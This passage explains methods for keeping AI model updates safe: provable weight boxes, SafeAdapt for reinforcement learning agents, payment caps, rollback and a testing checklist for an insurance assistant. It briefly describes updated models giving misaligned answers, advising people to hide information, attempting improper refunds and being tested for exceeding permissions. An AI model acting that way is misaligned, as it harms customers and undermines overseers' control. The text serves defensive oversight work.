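All of these methods start from an update and assess how much it changes the model's answers. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead work out in advance which weights are acceptable. They call an update method δ-safe if the updated model's average error, on a chosen measure, stays at or below δ whatever the new training data. A method that never changes the model is δ-safe if the original model meets this requirement, so the challenge is to find a δ-safe method that still allows useful learning.

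Their solution is a locally invariant domain, a connected region of weight values that contains the current weights and in which every setting provably meets the requirement. The regions they use are boxes, which set a minimum and maximum for each weight.

Suppose the insurance company has a simple filter that sends a claim to a human reviewer if

w·x + b > 0

where x is the amount in thousands of dollars. With w = 1 and b = −1, it refers every claim above $1,000. The company can accept some change in that threshold, but claims of $2,000 must always go to a reviewer, so 2w + b must stay above zero.

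Suppose the company lets each number change by up to 0.3. The worst case is w = 0.7 and b = −1.3, which gives 2 × 0.7 − 1.3 = 0.1. This is above zero, so every setting in the box still sends a $2,000 claim to a reviewer. If training produces the update (−0.6, +0.1), the new values would be w = 0.4 and b = −0.9. Then 2w + b would be −0.1, and a $2,000 claim would no longer go to a reviewer. The company clips the change in w to the edge of the box, which makes the update (−0.3, +0.1). The result is now 2 × 0.7 − 0.9 = 0.5, and the filter refers all claims above about $1,286.

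Mathematicians call this clipping a projection onto the box. Because the clipping happens after training, the guarantee holds for any training method and any data, including data an attacker has chosen. The box also stays fixed, so a long series of updates can't drift out of it.

Nobody can check the worst case by hand for a network with several layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which computes the lowest and highest value each unit could have for any weights in the box. It passes these ranges from layer to layer to get a range for the output. This takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. An optimization program then enlarges the box, with a penalty whenever the worst-case error exceeds δ.

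The worst-case error on a sample of customers can differ from the error for all customers, so the proof needs a safety margin. If the measure runs from 0 to 1, the error on N examples has to be at most

δ − √(ln(1/β)/(2N))

where β is now the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. If the company wants at most 10% errors and accepts a 5% chance of being wrong, the worst case on 1,000 examples can't exceed 6.1%. With 10,000 examples, it can be as high as 8.8%. The company should use examples that played no part in choosing the box.

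A smaller box can be more useful than a larger one. In the filter, changes of up to 0.1 in w and 0.7 in b are also safe, because 2 × 0.9 − 1.7 = 0.1. That box has a smaller area than the first one, but it leaves more room for an update that mainly needs to change b. If the company has some data from the next task, it can shape the box to suit that task. The researchers tested this on a small network that learned to recognize handwritten digits, two at a time. With an ordinary box, the network reached 20% accuracy on the second pair. When they used data from that pair to shape the box, accuracy rose to as much as 73%. Without such data, their best method reached 39%.

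Training on two of these tasks took 16 seconds without the method and 43 seconds with it, including 13 seconds to compute the box. The researchers also trained classifiers to recognize hate speech in one dataset, then updated them on five others. The method gave useful guarantees about accuracy on the original dataset, and the updated classifiers sometimes did as well on the new data as a classifier without a box.

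A box can also reveal fragility that black-box tests miss, because its safe size depends on the weights themselves. Suppose the two small networks that give identical answers but react very differently to training must keep their output above 0.5 for an input of 1. Each weight can fall by about 0.29 in the network with two weights of 1, but by only about 0.005 in the network with weights of 0.01 and 100.

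### Where the proof runs out

The method has not yet produced a guarantee for a whole language model. In the hate-speech experiments, the language models stayed frozen and only turned text into lists of numbers. The box covered a single layer that classified those lists, so the result gives no guarantee for a model that writes answers.

Depth is the main obstacle. In a chain of ten layers with one weight each, all equal to 1, changing every weight by 30% could shrink the output to 0.03 times its original size or enlarge it to 13.8 times. Keeping the output within 30% means limiting the change in each weight to less than 3%. Interval bounds also overestimate how much the output can change, because they ignore how units' values depend on each other. For example, z − z is always zero, but if a unit's value z lies between 0.7 and 1.3, the interval calculation gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. As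 a result, the early layers of a deep network can barely change.

A proof also covers only the property that someone wrote down. If the company requires 90% accuracy on average, an update could still concentrate the errors on elderly customers. It could also make the assistant ruder, unless the company had required politeness too. The company needs another box for every new requirement, and the weights have to stay inside all of them. If one box allows w to lie between 0.7 and 1.3 and another between 0.9 and 1.6, only values from 0.9 to 1.3 remain. With enough requirements, the remaining range may be too small for the assistant to learn much.

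### Keeping an agent's actions safe

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning agents that move around small grids. In Frozen Lake, an agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice.

The researchers list every state in which at least one action is unsafe, along with the safe actions in that state. In each of these states, the agent's most probable action must be safe. To make this requirement easier to optimize, they require the total probability of the M safe actions to exceed M/(M + 1). For example, if three of four actions are safe, their total probability must exceed 75%. At least one of them then has a probability above 25%, while the unsafe action has a probability below 25%, so the most probable action is safe. The researchers compute a box of weights in which this condition holds for every listed state,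 and clip the weights back into the box after every training step.

The agents then trained on a second layout with holes in different places. All the methods learned it perfectly, but they differed in what happened on the original layout:

| Training method | Dangerous states with a safe choice | Fully safe attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 88% | 10% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% |
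| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

Elastic weight consolidation only penalizes changes to important weights, so a strong enough reward can override it. Clipping doesn't allow that.

Again, the guarantee covers only what the researchers specified. In a second game, agents collected safe apples and avoided poisoned ones. SafeAdapt kept every choice safe, but the agent forgot much of how to do its job, and its reward on the original layout fell from 1.96 to 0.91, as it did with no restriction.

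The proof requires a complete list of dangerous states, which nobody could write for open-ended conversation. It also assumes that the agent always takes its most probable action. Language models usually sample actions according to their probabilities, so an unsafe action with a probability of 24% would occur about a quarter of the time.

### Limits outside the weights

Some limits hold for every possible setting of the weights because ordinary software enforces them. If the payment system rejects any refund above $200 and pays out no more than $5,000 a day, no update to the assistant can change that, provided the assistant can't edit the payment system or find another way to pay. If staff would notice a serious problem within three days, the company could lose at most $15,000 in refunds. However, valid refunds above the cap have to wait for a person.

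Access limits don't control what the assistant says, so it could still give a customer disastrous medical advice without using any tool. They can also hide a decline in its behavior. Anisimov and colleagues warn that when software overrides unsafe actions, it may mask that an agent has forgotten how to behave safely. The company should therefore log every refund that the payment system blocks. If the assistant attempted two improper refunds last week and 40 this week, the update has damaged it, even though no money has left the company.

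Retesting can catch behavior that permissions can't block, as long as the tests include cues from the training data. Even with a coding template in the prompt, the GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues had tried to repair gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time. A tester would need about 730 answers in that format to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Results for individual questions also matter, because an average can hide the worst case. For some questions, misalignment fell as the share of bad training data rose.

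Rollback limits how long a bad update stays in use. The company should decide in advance which results will trigger it and who can order it, and should practice restoring the model together with its prompts and memory. The company also needs a list of each version's decisions so that staff can correct the wrong ones.

### Checking one proposed update

Suppose the company wants to train its assistant on 2,000 conversations about a new flood policy. A sensible approach is to run the checks that take the least effort first, and to let the newly trained assistant talk to customers only at the end.

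1. Before training, staff write down what should change and what shouldn't. Correct answers about flood claims should rise from 70% to at least 90%. The assistant must still refuse at least 97% of improper refunds, and at most one answer in 1,000 to unrelated questions may be harmful.
2. They confirm that the prompts, tools, permissions and code match the approved version. They check where the conversations came from and how the training will score answers, remove bad examples, and add 5% of safe ones.
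3. They train an isolated copy, starting from the approved checkpoint. If any part of the system has a proven box, they clip its weights and confirm that the final file lies inside.
4. They measure the KL divergence per response from the original approved version, not just from last week's. It is 0.4 nats on flood questions, where they expected a large change, and 0.006 on unrelated ones. A high figure on unrelated questions would have stopped the update, but a low one only allows testing to continue.
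5. They test the copy's answers. It gets 93% of flood questions right and refuses 98% of improper refunds. But when unrelated questions have the layout of a claim form, 12 of 3,000 answers advise people to hide information. The old version gave no such answers, so the update fails.
6. They discard the copy and look for the cause, which turns out to be a group of chats about what to leave off a form. They remove these, return to the approved checkpoint and repeat steps 3 to 5 with new questions. This time, none of the 3,000 answers is harmful, which supports a rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence.
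7. They test the whole system with its real memory and tools, and try to make it exceed its permissions. If the company has promised that the assistant lacks a dangerous ability, they also fine-tune a separate copy to see whether the ability is now easier to bring out.
8. They release the update to 5% of customers, or about 100 conversations a week, and have people read them all. A fault that affects 1% of conversations has a 63% chance of appearing in the first week and a 95% chance within three weeks. If the trial goes well, everyone gets the new version, and the old one stays ready to restore.

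A three-week trial is too long for a product that updates weekly, let alone every five hours. The company can release updates less often, or include more customers in the trial and accept that a fault will reach more of them. If it shortens the trial instead, it should reduce what the assistant may do without a person's approval.
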